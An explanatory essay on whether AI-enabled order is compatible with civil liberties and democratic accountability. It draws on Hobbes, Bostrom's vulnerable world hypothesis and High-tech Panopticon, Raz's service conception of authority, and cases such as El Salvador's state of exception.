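# Whether AI-enabled order is compatible with civil liberties and democratic accountability

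## What AI-enabled order is and what it might threaten

AI-enabled order is a stable social order in which the authorities rely largely on artificial intelligence to monitor, decide and enforce. Examples range from a city police force that runs face recognition on its cameras to a hypothetical world government whose inspectors are all software. Supporters expect less crime and, more importantly, protection from catastrophes that ordinary policing would miss. Critics fear that the same systems would leave people unable to refuse, criticise or replace whoever runs them. The two sides disagree about whether people could have this safety and still keep their civil liberties and their control over government.

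Parts of such an order are already in use. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) applies that term to automated systems that exercise power over people by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. His examples include software that informs bail decisions, allocates visas and filters online speech. He thinks it matters little whether a system strictly counts as AI, since much older kinds of automation raise many of the same problems.

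### Three arrangements

How much to fear from AI-enabled order depends a good deal on which part of governing the software does. In a hypothetical case, an existing pathogen could kill millions, and a trained person could make it from mail-order DNA in a modest laboratory. The government wants to be sure that nobody does.

Under *AI-assisted rule*, human rulers make the decisions and use AI for monitoring and enforcement. For example, a health ministry draws up a list of banned DNA sequences. AI systems read every order sent to a DNA supplier, watch the laboratory cameras and flag suspects, and police officers visit the suspects. A researcher who thinks the ban is a mistake can complain to the ministry, sue, or vote against the government, provided those channels work.

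Under *charter enforcement*, people write the rules once and AI systems apply them without asking an official each time. An assembly might restrict the pathogen to four named laboratories, and the systems would then cancel orders and lock equipment by themselves. The researcher would have to take her objection to whoever can amend the charter, or to an appeal body if the drafters created one. If the charter provides for neither, she has nobody to go to.

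Under *rule by AI*, sometimes called algocracy, the systems also make the governing decisions, such as which pathogens are too dangerous to study, how much medical research to give up for safety, and how far to intrude into private homes. A handover is the transfer of such decisions, rather than mere tasks, from people to AI systems. After a handover, people's objections can affect decisions only as much as the systems allow, unless people have kept some power to overrule the systems.

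Under Lazar's test, an AI system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have acted otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. Software that only applies fixed rules fails the test, and the power belongs to the people who installed it. A system may pass if it has learned its own behaviour and acts at a speed and scale its owners cannot control. It does not have to be conscious. Lazar thinks chatbots already have power over their users, but this seems to apply the test too loosely, since their makers can retrain or withdraw them.

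Real cases can mix these arrangements. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments wanted smartphone apps that would trace an infected person's contacts. The apps would probably have worked best as a supplement to human contact tracers, but this would have required a central database of who had met whom. The apps could run properly only through a Bluetooth protocol developed by Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that could not feed into manual tracing. They may have struck the right balance between privacy and health, but Lazar objects that the decision belonged to public health authorities. Human officials were nominally governing with digital tools, but the companies made the most important choice.

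Charter enforcement can also turn into rule by AI, because someone has to interpret the charter. For example, someone must decide whether a vaccine laboratory that works with a weakened strain breaks the rule. If the AI system decides and nobody can overrule it, then the AI rules in exactly the cases that people care about. The legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. When the choice was to pull a lever, all four intervened more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing a man off a bridge, or giving up one patient for five others, Claude was very hesitant and the other three models were willing. The researchers then told the models which moral theory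 to follow. Gemini responded well, Mistral somewhat, Llama barely, and Claude was hard to move towards a utilitarian answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, the people who write a charter cannot assume that the system enforcing it will weigh lives and liberties as they would.

### Authority, legitimacy and accountability

An armed gang can compel obedience on the streets it controls, but an authority also claims the right to give binding directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the term "de facto authority" for a state that keeps public order and that people generally obey because many of them think it has that right. Legitimacy is what actually gives an authority the right to rule. Some philosophers think this right is only a permission to issue and enforce commands, while others think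 it is a power to impose a duty to obey.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a government has the right to rule, which is separate from whether it has that right. The two are easy to confuse because many social scientists call a government legitimate when its people accept it. That usage goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who traced the belief to tradition, to a leader's charisma or to trust in legality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. The distinction matters more once a government has AI, because perceived legitimacy could then rise a long way without the government becoming any better. Engel points out that governments have always managed perceptions and can now use AI to tailor the message to each citizen.

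Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) draws two kinds from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy, or government *by* the people, requires that binding decisions come from the preferences of those who must obey them, usually because they chose the rulers. Output legitimacy, or government *for* the people, depends on how well the rulers serve the common interest. Besides efficiency, Scharpf includes individual rights, independent courts and checks on power in output legitimacy, because they limit what a government may do to its own people. An authority that prevented every epidemic by jailing whomever it liked would therefore fall short on output as well as input legitimacy.

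Engel and two co-authors ran a laboratory experiment to test whether people want a say for its own sake or for what it gets them. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. They could pay to have the recipient chosen by vote instead of at random. The more influence a voting system gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most also believed, correctly, that other voters would pick recipients they themselves found acceptable, and the researchers concluded that participants had wanted the vote mainly as a way to get the result. The finding is suggestive at most, because donations in a student experiment are very different from police powers.

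Accountability is narrower than legitimacy. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats it as a relation between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. It has three parts:

- Transparency: the actor must inform the forum about its conduct.
- Answerability: the forum can question the actor, who has to explain and justify what it did.
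- Sanction: the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanction", because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still win redress. Consequences include a veto or a forced resignation, and they need only be possible. For Bovens, transparency alone is not accountability. Suppose the pathogen authority published a daily log of every DNA order it had blocked, so the researcher could read why her order failed. The authority would still be unaccountable if no court or committee could demand a justification and act on a bad one.

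Bovens also distinguishes accountability from participation, because accountability comes after the act and participation before the decision. Participation is part of self-determination, in which a people makes and remakes the rules it lives under. Civil liberties are freedoms protected against the authority, such as privacy, speech, association and due process (a fair procedure before the state punishes anyone).

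A country can have some of these goods without the others. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele won a second term by a landslide in February 2024, although the constitution prohibited immediate re-election, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025). His government has fought the country's gangs under a state of exception since March 2022. The latest extension, to 26 December 2026, continues to suspend the right to a defence, the time limit on detention before a hearing, and the privacy of communications, according to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción* (2026). The government says police have detained more than 93,694 people and courts have convicted more than 12,500, or about 13 for every 100 detained. Amnesty International's *El Salvador* (2026) reports at least 470 deaths in custody. One police officer told Amnesty's researchers that judges first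 see detainees after fifteen days, then "simply read the list and confirm everything".

The campaign has also made Salvadorans safer. Human Rights Watch severely criticizes Bukele in its *World Report 2026* (2026) but accepts that gang violence has markedly declined. A July 2026 news report, *Amnesty warns of 'crimes against humanity' in El Salvador jails*, ranks him among the most popular leaders in Latin America. So an elected government has delivered safety and is widely seen as legitimate, while due process has collapsed. Accountability is weakening too. In July 2025 the assembly, which Bukele's party controls, abolished presidential term limits.

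Hong Kong under Britain was close to the reverse. For 156 years the Crown appointed its governor, and it held no meaningful election until 1991. Yet Fareed Zakaria, in *The Rise of Illiberal Democracy* (1997), judged that its government protected basic rights and ran fair courts. He calls such a system a liberal autocracy. The governor answered to a forum in London, and residents could not remove the people who guaranteed their liberties. Zakaria also thought the opposite failing was common. Using Freedom House ratings for 1996–97, he found that half of the countries between dictatorship and settled democracy did better on political rights than on civil liberties, up from 22 per cent seven years before.

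### What AI changes about power

El Salvador's campaign relied on many police officers to make the arrests, prosecutors to file the charges and judges to approve the lists. Serving and retired officers later described to Amnesty International a system of detention quotas, verbal orders and pressure to fabricate records. Any ruler who depends on human staff runs the risk that they will leak information, stall or refuse orders. An authority that replaced most of them with software would be free of this restraint, which doesn't depend on a constitution, and outsiders would lose some of their best witnesses.

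AI also reduces the labour that surveillance requires. The number of people watching the screens used to limit what a camera network could do, but Lazar notes that face recognition removes this limit and permits near-universal tracking. Employers can already use software to check all of their workers' messages for breaches of the rules. Governments gain in the same way. Engel explains that once some part of life leaves digital traces, the cost of auditing it falls drastically and enforcement can become nearly perfect. An authority might allow an activity only after the system has received proof of compliance. In the pathogen case, the DNA synthesiser would not start without a valid licence. This preventive policing stops the prohibited act before anyone carries it out. With no defendant and no trial, people lose one of the places where they can challenge a bad rule.

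Speed also limits oversight, because the supervisors of a system that handles millions of cases a day can review only a sample, long after the event. Engel expects AI to let lawmakers write much more specific rules, which would shift discretion from the administrators who apply general rules to the people who draft the rules. An official who saw that a case was unusual would then have less room to treat it differently.

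Lazar's three measures of power help to sort these effects. *Degree* is how substantial and robust the power's effects on a person are. Automation raises it even when penalties stay the same, because it makes them more certain. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-a-hundred chance of detection costs an offender $10 on average, but with certain detection it costs the full $1,000. *Scope* is how much of a person's life the power can reach, and it grows as people do more through systems that someone else can adjust. *Concentration* concerns how many people a single agent has power over. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. An individual could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts, but the head of the company behind COMPAS could do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

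More power of this kind can still be an improvement. Weak enforcement also harms people, and Engel observes that it often fails some groups worse than others and makes honest people less willing to comply. Better targeting could mean less intrusion for most people. AI also makes it far easier for dissatisfied citizens to organise and found new parties. The technology does not determine whether citizens or the government would gain more from these changes.

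### Where the main positions part

People who put order first think some dangers are so grave that preventing them matters more than who chose the authority. Thomas Hobbes thought a sovereign was legitimate as long as it protected its subjects, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has sketched how near-total surveillance might guard against catastrophe. Others judge a government by its results and would accept an authority, human or artificial, that governs people better than they would govern themselves. Defenders of self-government think even excellent rule is illegitimate if the people under it have no real part in making it. Lazar leans towards this view, holding that good results may outweigh the objection to unauthorised power but cannot remove it. A fourth group would accept a very powerful authority only if rights, courts and other checks can actually stop it.

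Much of their disagreement concerns three questions. The first is whether people could still correct or remove an authority that no longer needed their labour or cooperation, or whether the result would be lock-in, where an institution or set of values becomes so firmly fixed that later generations cannot change it. The second is how much AI surveillance has so far reduced crime and restricted liberty. The third is whether new institutions, or a change in what people value, could make acceptable an order that would be oppressive under present institutions and values.

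## The case for putting order first to prevent catastrophe

### Hobbes on fear and obedience

The classic argument for putting order first comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), published after a decade in which England went through civil war, the execution of its king and a republic that depended on its army. Hobbes argues that if nobody had the power to keep order, there would be no law, so nothing would count as unjust, and people would own things only for as long as they could keep them. Even the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth or with help from others, so nobody could feel safe. Life would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish and short". Hobbes thinks people who love liberty still accept restraints on it because they want to escape this condition and stay alive.

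Hobbes describes two ways a ruler can gain power. Under sovereignty by institution, people agree with one another to obey whichever man or assembly the majority chooses. The agreement also binds those who voted against the choice, as he explains in the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*. Under sovereignty by acquisition, people submit to a conqueror so that he will spare their lives.

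Hobbes argues in the chapter *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* that a promise to obey a conqueror is binding even though the conqueror extorted it. People who choose a sovereign also act from fear, he reasons, though they fear one another rather than the man they choose. If fear made a promise void, nobody in any state would have a duty to obey. But Hobbes overlooks an important difference in who makes the threat. A conqueror creates the danger that he then offers to lift, whereas a judge appointed by two neighbours who fear each other has threatened neither of them.

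Hobbes does limit the victor's right to rule. That right comes from the loser's promise to obey, not from the victory itself, and the loser owes service only once the victor trusts him with his bodily liberty. A captive in chains owes nothing, and may justly escape or even kill his captor. It is unclear whether Hobbes would count people under total surveillance as servants or captives. They could move about freely, as a servant can, but the system would exist because its operators trusted none of them.

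For Hobbes, the sovereign's authority has no limits, however he came to power. He makes the laws, judges disputes, and decides which doctrines are acceptable and what peace requires, and his subjects may not punish him. Hobbes accepts that people can imagine many bad results of such power, but he thinks the results of not having it are "much worse". He also argues that limiting the sovereign would take a stronger power, which would then be the real sovereign. To the objection that no people has ever accepted such authority, he replies by asking which kingdom has long been free of sedition and civil war. That reply is weaker now, because many states whose courts and voters can check their rulers have kept the peace at home for generations.

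### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) gives a reason to think this peace might not last. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

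His main illustration is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined history, physicists in the 1930s find a way to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could try to ban nuclear physics, but banned physicists would talk, and foreign ones would rediscover the method. They could also confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Eventually a large number of people would be able to destroy a city, including a few who wanted to.

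Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
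- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

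He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | Easy nuclear weapons |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear power that strikes first can escape retaliation |
| Type-2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
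| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that its users overlook | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

The Type-1 vulnerability matters most for surveillance. Its severity depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

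Bostrom then finds that most of the possible defences give only partial protection. Stopping all invention would be close to impossible, and a catastrophe in itself. Slowing down selected dangerous technologies makes sense but mostly delays the danger. Secrecy works until somebody else makes the same discovery. Controls on materials work for uranium but would not work for a material as common as glass. Efforts to change people's motives would have to reach almost everyone who wants mass destruction. Deterrence fails with people who don't care what happens to them, and Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies for governing advanced AI, makes the same point about suicide terrorists.

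This leaves preventive policing inside states and effective governance above them. Policing would stop a lone attacker but not a war between governments, and a treaty would not stop the lone attacker. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, the world would need both, because a single state that declined to watch its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state, even one that governs well and refuses only because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. This would severely weaken self-determination, because other states would have grounds to override a people's vote against surveillance, even if they had debated it first.

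### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective preventive policing might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI interprets in real time, including hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. Only the few wearers who ignore repeated warnings are arrested. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Encrypting messages would not hide them, because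 the cameras could see the screen.

The sketch includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and AI and human overseers watch the officers. In one variation, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Bostrom also suggests that the system might need permission from each of several independent bodies to run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds the idea of AI monitors whose memories the operators wipe. These measures would make it harder for an officer to spy on a neighbour, but they would do much less to help somebody who disagreed with the list of forbidden acts. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

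Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone on Earth for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Covering 8 billion people would cost $1.12 trillion, which is under 1 per cent if world GDP is above $112 trillion, roughly its level in the mid-2020s. The $140 is only an illustration, and Bostrom does not estimate what the tags and the network would really cost. At that price, one officer paid $14,000 a year would use up the whole budget for a hundred people, so software would have to do nearly all of the watching. That looks more realistic than it did in 2019, given how much of this labour AI can already replace.

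Bostrom would have governments build such a system before they need it, if they build it at all. The system would take many years to build, but the authorities could have only days or hours to respond if, for example, a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. In theory, they could develop the capacity in advance and keep it on standby, using only a small part of it until an emergency came. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to activate the full system. He quotes a warning that cameras in homes, which officials could switch on only with a warrant, might operate lawfully for years and then come under the control of someone who panicked or meant harm. He answers that a careful project in calm times might prevent a government from rushing through a more dangerous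 one in a crisis.

Keeping the system on standby also creates a problem that his safeguards do not solve. Somebody would have to decide within hours to switch it on, and might be unable to explain why, since the explanation could teach people how to build the weapon. In that case Parliament could not openly question or judge the decision, and accountability as Bovens defines it requires both. A small committee with security clearance might be able to do so in private, but everyone else would have to trust its conclusions.

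Bostrom claims less than his critics often suppose. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It gives a reason in favour, which is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, but leaves open whether that reason outweighs the dangers. The argument also supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. The equipment could be used more broadly, however, because a necklace that can recognise bomb-making can also recognise a protest meeting. Bostrom expects the system to pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement, so its owners would have a financial reason to use it widely from the start.

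Bostrom also grants that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose protection on everyone else in an emergency. This is close to Hobbes's sovereignty by acquisition, but Hobbes thinks that people who submitted to such a power would owe it obedience. Bostrom says only that it could prevent the catastrophe, and that the means might not be fully legitimate.

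### False alarms

Bostrom does not say how often the AI would make mistakes, although this matters a great deal. The error rates below are invented for illustration. If one person in a million is a plotter, there are 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people. Both examples assume that the detector catches 99.9 per cent of them, but they differ in how often it wrongly flags other people.

| | Wrongly flags 0.01% | Wrongly flags 0.1% |
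|---|---|---|
| Plotters caught | 7,992 | 7,992 |
| Plotters missed | 8 | 8 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 800,000 | about 8 million |
| Innocent people per plotter | about 100 | about 1,000 |

Because innocent people outnumber plotters by a million to one, even the better detector is wrong about 99 of every 100 people it flags. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The better detector roughly meets that standard, but using it would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people. The other detector's error rate of one in a thousand would be very good for most purposes, but it would jail ten times as many innocent people per plotter as the standard allows.

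Officers could clear most false alarms by looking at the feed and asking a question, so the Panopticon would not have to jail everyone it flagged. If they correctly cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged by the better detector, about 8,000 would remain, or one per plotter. But if they also wrongly cleared 1 per cent of the flagged plotters, about 80 more plotters would get away, ten times as many as the software had missed.

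These figures assume that the system judges each person once, but the tags would run all the time. If the better detector made a fresh and independent judgement every day, it would wrongly flag about 3.6 per cent of people at least once in a year, or nearly 290 million. Real errors would not be independent. The system would probably flag the same people repeatedly because of their unusual habits or jobs, amateur chemists for example, so fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but each of them much more often.

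The harm the eight missed plotters could do depends on their weapon. If each destroyed one city, the result would be horrific but well short of what Bostrom means by devastation. If each could release a pathogen that killed billions, the system would have failed at its main purpose. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* adds that a surveillance system that seemed to work would make people prepare less for its failure.

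### Whether the ruler is the greater danger

John Locke gave the best-known answer to Hobbes in his *Second Treatise of Government*. He thought that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands a hundred thousand others is much worse off than a person exposed to a hundred thousand separate individuals. In his view, people who submit to an absolute ruler to escape disorder therefore put themselves in greater danger.

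*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending political liberty and technological progress, applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's argument. Many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that states caused within their own borders. A world surveillance state would have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and hold back any technology that might strengthen a rival. It would also want advanced weapons and AI for itself, including some of the technologies it was supposed to guard against. The essay probably goes too far in treating these incentives as almost irresistible, since governments differ widely in how they use their power. But Bostrom's argument depends on a government that would use its powers well for a very long time, and he does not explain how to get one.

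Bostrom concedes much of this. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, he says, political progress might end, because the regime could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way. He also considers the possibility that rulers might kill much of their own population once an AI police force could put down any revolt and robots could replace the workers. He expects that such rulers would usually have less reason to do so, since they would be secure and automation would make it cheap to keep everyone comfortable. But the population would have no way to make the rulers treat them well.

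His remaining reply is that some extra risk of tyranny may be worth accepting, but whether it is depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that easy mass destruction becomes possible this century, and that the Panopticon would prevent nine out of ten of the resulting catastrophes, removing 9 percentage points of risk. If permanent tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe, the system is worth having only if it adds less than 9 points to the risk of tyranny. Someone who thinks that total surveillance leads to tyranny one time in four should therefore reject it, but should be tempted if they think the chance is one in fifty.

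Repression may also produce more of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to hate humanity. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance creates more would-be destroyers, who then seem to justify further surveillance. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and he offers no figures.

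One of Bostrom's estimates suggests that repression would have to increase the number of willing attackers greatly to change the overall picture. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. It could be anything from one to many thousands. If each power of ten in that range is about equally likely, Bostrom reckons that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. By the same logic, if repression doubled their number, the risk would rise by a similarly modest amount, though a tenfold increase would be much more serious. Ćirković does not accuse Bostrom of promoting totalitarianism, and accepts that something like the Panopticon could prove necessary if the world is unlucky enough.

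### How real the danger is

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Bostrom looked for new advantages of strong government without looking equally hard for new disadvantages. He also doubted that individuals and small groups are becoming more dangerous, since he had never seen a data series that showed it. Hanson later added a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared historical weapons by lethality per dollar. An AK-47 rifle scored about the same as a nuclear weapon, and Sandberg found no strong trend in how much damage small actors could do.

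This is a good reason to doubt casual claims that terrorists are becoming ever deadlier. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which concerns a discovery that nobody has made yet. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who knew a great deal about explosives, was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy could not have learned otherwise from any trend in conventional explosives. Hanson's data also stop in 2018, so they cannot show what a lone attacker could do with 2026 AI systems.

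Hanson also cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. He argues that policymakers who reason from extreme and unlikely scenarios may choose badly, because other extreme scenarios, such as a permanent world dictatorship, would justify the opposite policies. He thinks governments handle such scenarios especially poorly, and gives their response to alarming predictions about nanotechnology as an example.

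Emergency laws can also outlast the fear that prompted them. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* (2025) warns that this could happen with the fear that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Some leading AI researchers have called for expert agencies that can act swiftly, and the article argues that in a future panic, experts might dismiss public consultation, judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries. Even the European Union's AI Act, which elected representatives debated and approved, has periodic reviews but no expiry date that would force lawmakers to reconsider it properly.

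Bostrom's case for building early partly answers this, because legislators who are not frightened have time to write better safeguards. But the emergency he describes might never end, since he says the world becomes permanently vulnerable if no technology can protect people against a black ball. A time limit on emergency powers works when the danger passes, but under a permanent threat each renewal would be as easy to justify as the first.

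### Defence without surveillance

An alternative is to make attacks less harmful, so that the authorities don't need to catch every attacker. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could all blunt a biological attack without requiring anyone to wear a camera. The essay also suggests blast-resistant buildings and more widely scattered homes as a defense if nuclear weapons became easy to make. It concludes that faster and broader research makes people safer, because each dangerous technology probably has a countermeasure and researchers would find it sooner.

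But an antidote protects people only once they have it. An attacker may need to use a pathogen only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people first. Some weapons may have no antidote. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Still, surveillance has to meet a similarly demanding standard, as the eight missed plotters show. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* therefore recommends several overlapping defences, so that the failure of one would not be fatal.

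Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but is very reluctant to accept the Panopticon. He asks whether engineers and lawmakers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have today. He does not yet have a design, but he finds some encouragement in Apple, which knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet seems to have done individuals relatively little harm. He also expects easy improvements, because most surveillance systems have developed with little outside oversight.

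Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with narrower measures in the fields that look most dangerous. In biology, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that private buyers would not own synthesis machines. Laboratories could also run background checks on staff who handle the riskiest material. These rules would burden thousands of specialists but no one else. They would not protect against a weapon that people could make from glass and batteries.

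## The case for judging AI authority by its results

Bostrom's argument for surveillance applies only where the alternative is catastrophe. A more general view is that an authority is legitimate whenever people do better by following it than by deciding for themselves. If that is right, it matters much less whether the authority is a person or a machine, or whether it was elected.

### Raz's service conception

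The best-known version of this view comes from a legal philosopher, Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that a legitimate authority helps its subjects do what they already have good reason to do. Nikolas Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains its main parts:

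- The normal justification thesis: people must act better on the reasons that apply to them if they try to follow the authority's commands than if they do not.
- The dependence thesis: the authority must base its commands on those same reasons, not on interests of its own.
- The pre-emption thesis: a command replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons, instead of being one more thing to weigh.
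- The independence condition: the matter must be one where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.

Raz thinks reasons are facts, which hold whether or not people know about them. Someone with a peanut allergy has a reason to avoid peanuts even if nobody knows she has it.

### Evacuation orders

Suppose an AI system monitors the rain gauges and levees in a river town and orders evacuations street by street. An independent office has checked 1,000 past cases against what happened, and anyone can look up the results. In this invented record, the system was right 970 times, while residents relying on their own judgement would have been right 800 times.

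A resident who obeys only when she agrees will be right 800 times, because she does what she would have done anyway. If she always obeys, she will be right 970 times. She gets the extra 170 only by following orders she thinks are wrong. This is the reasoning behind the pre-emption thesis.

The system meets the other conditions too. Its orders are based on reasons the residents themselves have, such as staying alive and avoiding needless evacuations. If the operators had tuned it to save insurers money, it would fail the dependence thesis even if most of its orders turned out well. Few people care about working out for themselves when a levee will break. Raz would still limit the system's authority to particular people and subjects. A hydrologist who can forecast the river better than the system would not have to defer to it, and its success with floods gives it no authority over taxes.

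Travis Quigley objects that, by Raz's own standard, complete deference is not the best policy. A habit of obeying that people can break when something is clearly wrong would probably lead to better results. Suppose that in 10 of its 30 mistakes, the system sent people towards a visibly collapsed bridge. A resident who disobeyed only in those cases would be right 980 times out of 1,000. But if she also overrode more than ten correct orders, she would do worse than if she had always obeyed. Quigley's view may differ little from Raz's, since Raz can allow that a command excludes some reasons and not others.

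The town's record already depends on a value judgement. Suppose the system orders people out whenever it puts the chance of a flood at 5 per cent or more. If its forecasts are accurate, 19 of every 20 evacuations ordered at exactly 5 per cent will be unnecessary. With a threshold of 20 per cent, only 4 of every 5 evacuations ordered at exactly 20 per cent would be unnecessary, but more floods would catch people at home. Nobody can tell from rain gauges which threshold is better, so someone has to choose one before the orders can be counted as right or wrong.

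Now suppose the town asks the system whether to stay on the flood plain. Staying would preserve a 300-year-old town and its farms, but several people would probably die in floods over the next fifty years. Moving uphill would prevent those deaths but break up the community. The system might predict both outcomes very well. But no later measurement could show that it had chosen correctly, because anyone scoring the choice would first have to decide how many lives the community was worth. A long record of good evacuation orders is little evidence that the system would answer that question well.

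Raz can accept that the question has a right answer. An AI might in principle identify the residents' reasons better than they do, but they would have no good way of knowing that it had, and it may matter more here that they decide for themselves than that they decide well. Kirby explains that Raz sees autonomous people as "part creators" of their own moral world, because they give themselves new reasons by taking on projects and commitments. If the residents commit to restoring the old town, they gain a reason to stay that the system could not have discovered beforehand.

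The theory also has difficulty settling how much people must know about an authority. Adriana Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds that some of Raz's writings support such a requirement and others conflict with it. The requirement would deny authority to an AI that governed better but could not show it, but dropping it means an AI could have authority over people who had good grounds to think it was harming them. The problem is worse when the authority is far more capable than its subjects, which is the situation *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines.

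Another criticism, made in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, is that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. Suppose two governments make equally good laws, but one won an election and the other took power in a coup. If people do equally well by obeying either, the thesis gives them no reason to regard only the elected government as legitimate.

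### Rule by people who know more

The idea that the competent should rule goes back at least to Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings. The modern term is epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, and its best-known defence is the philosopher Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016). Brennan compares ignorant voters to jurors who convict a defendant without listening to the evidence. He thinks citizens should not have to accept political decisions made this way, just as the defendant should not have to accept the verdict. In one of his proposals, everyone still votes but also takes a test of political knowledge, and statisticians then estimate what the same public would have chosen if it had been better informed.

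Others think even the best-informed people are not good enough at governing. In *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Bartlett (2016) points out that few people can keep more than nine unrelated items in mind, while a government has to deal with nearly 200 countries. He also blames vested interests, group loyalty and poorly controlled emotion for a long history of misrule. He adds that presidents of the United States, unlike its school bus drivers, don't have to pass a test. He thinks people could come to trust machines with government, since they already trust them with aircraft and stock markets.

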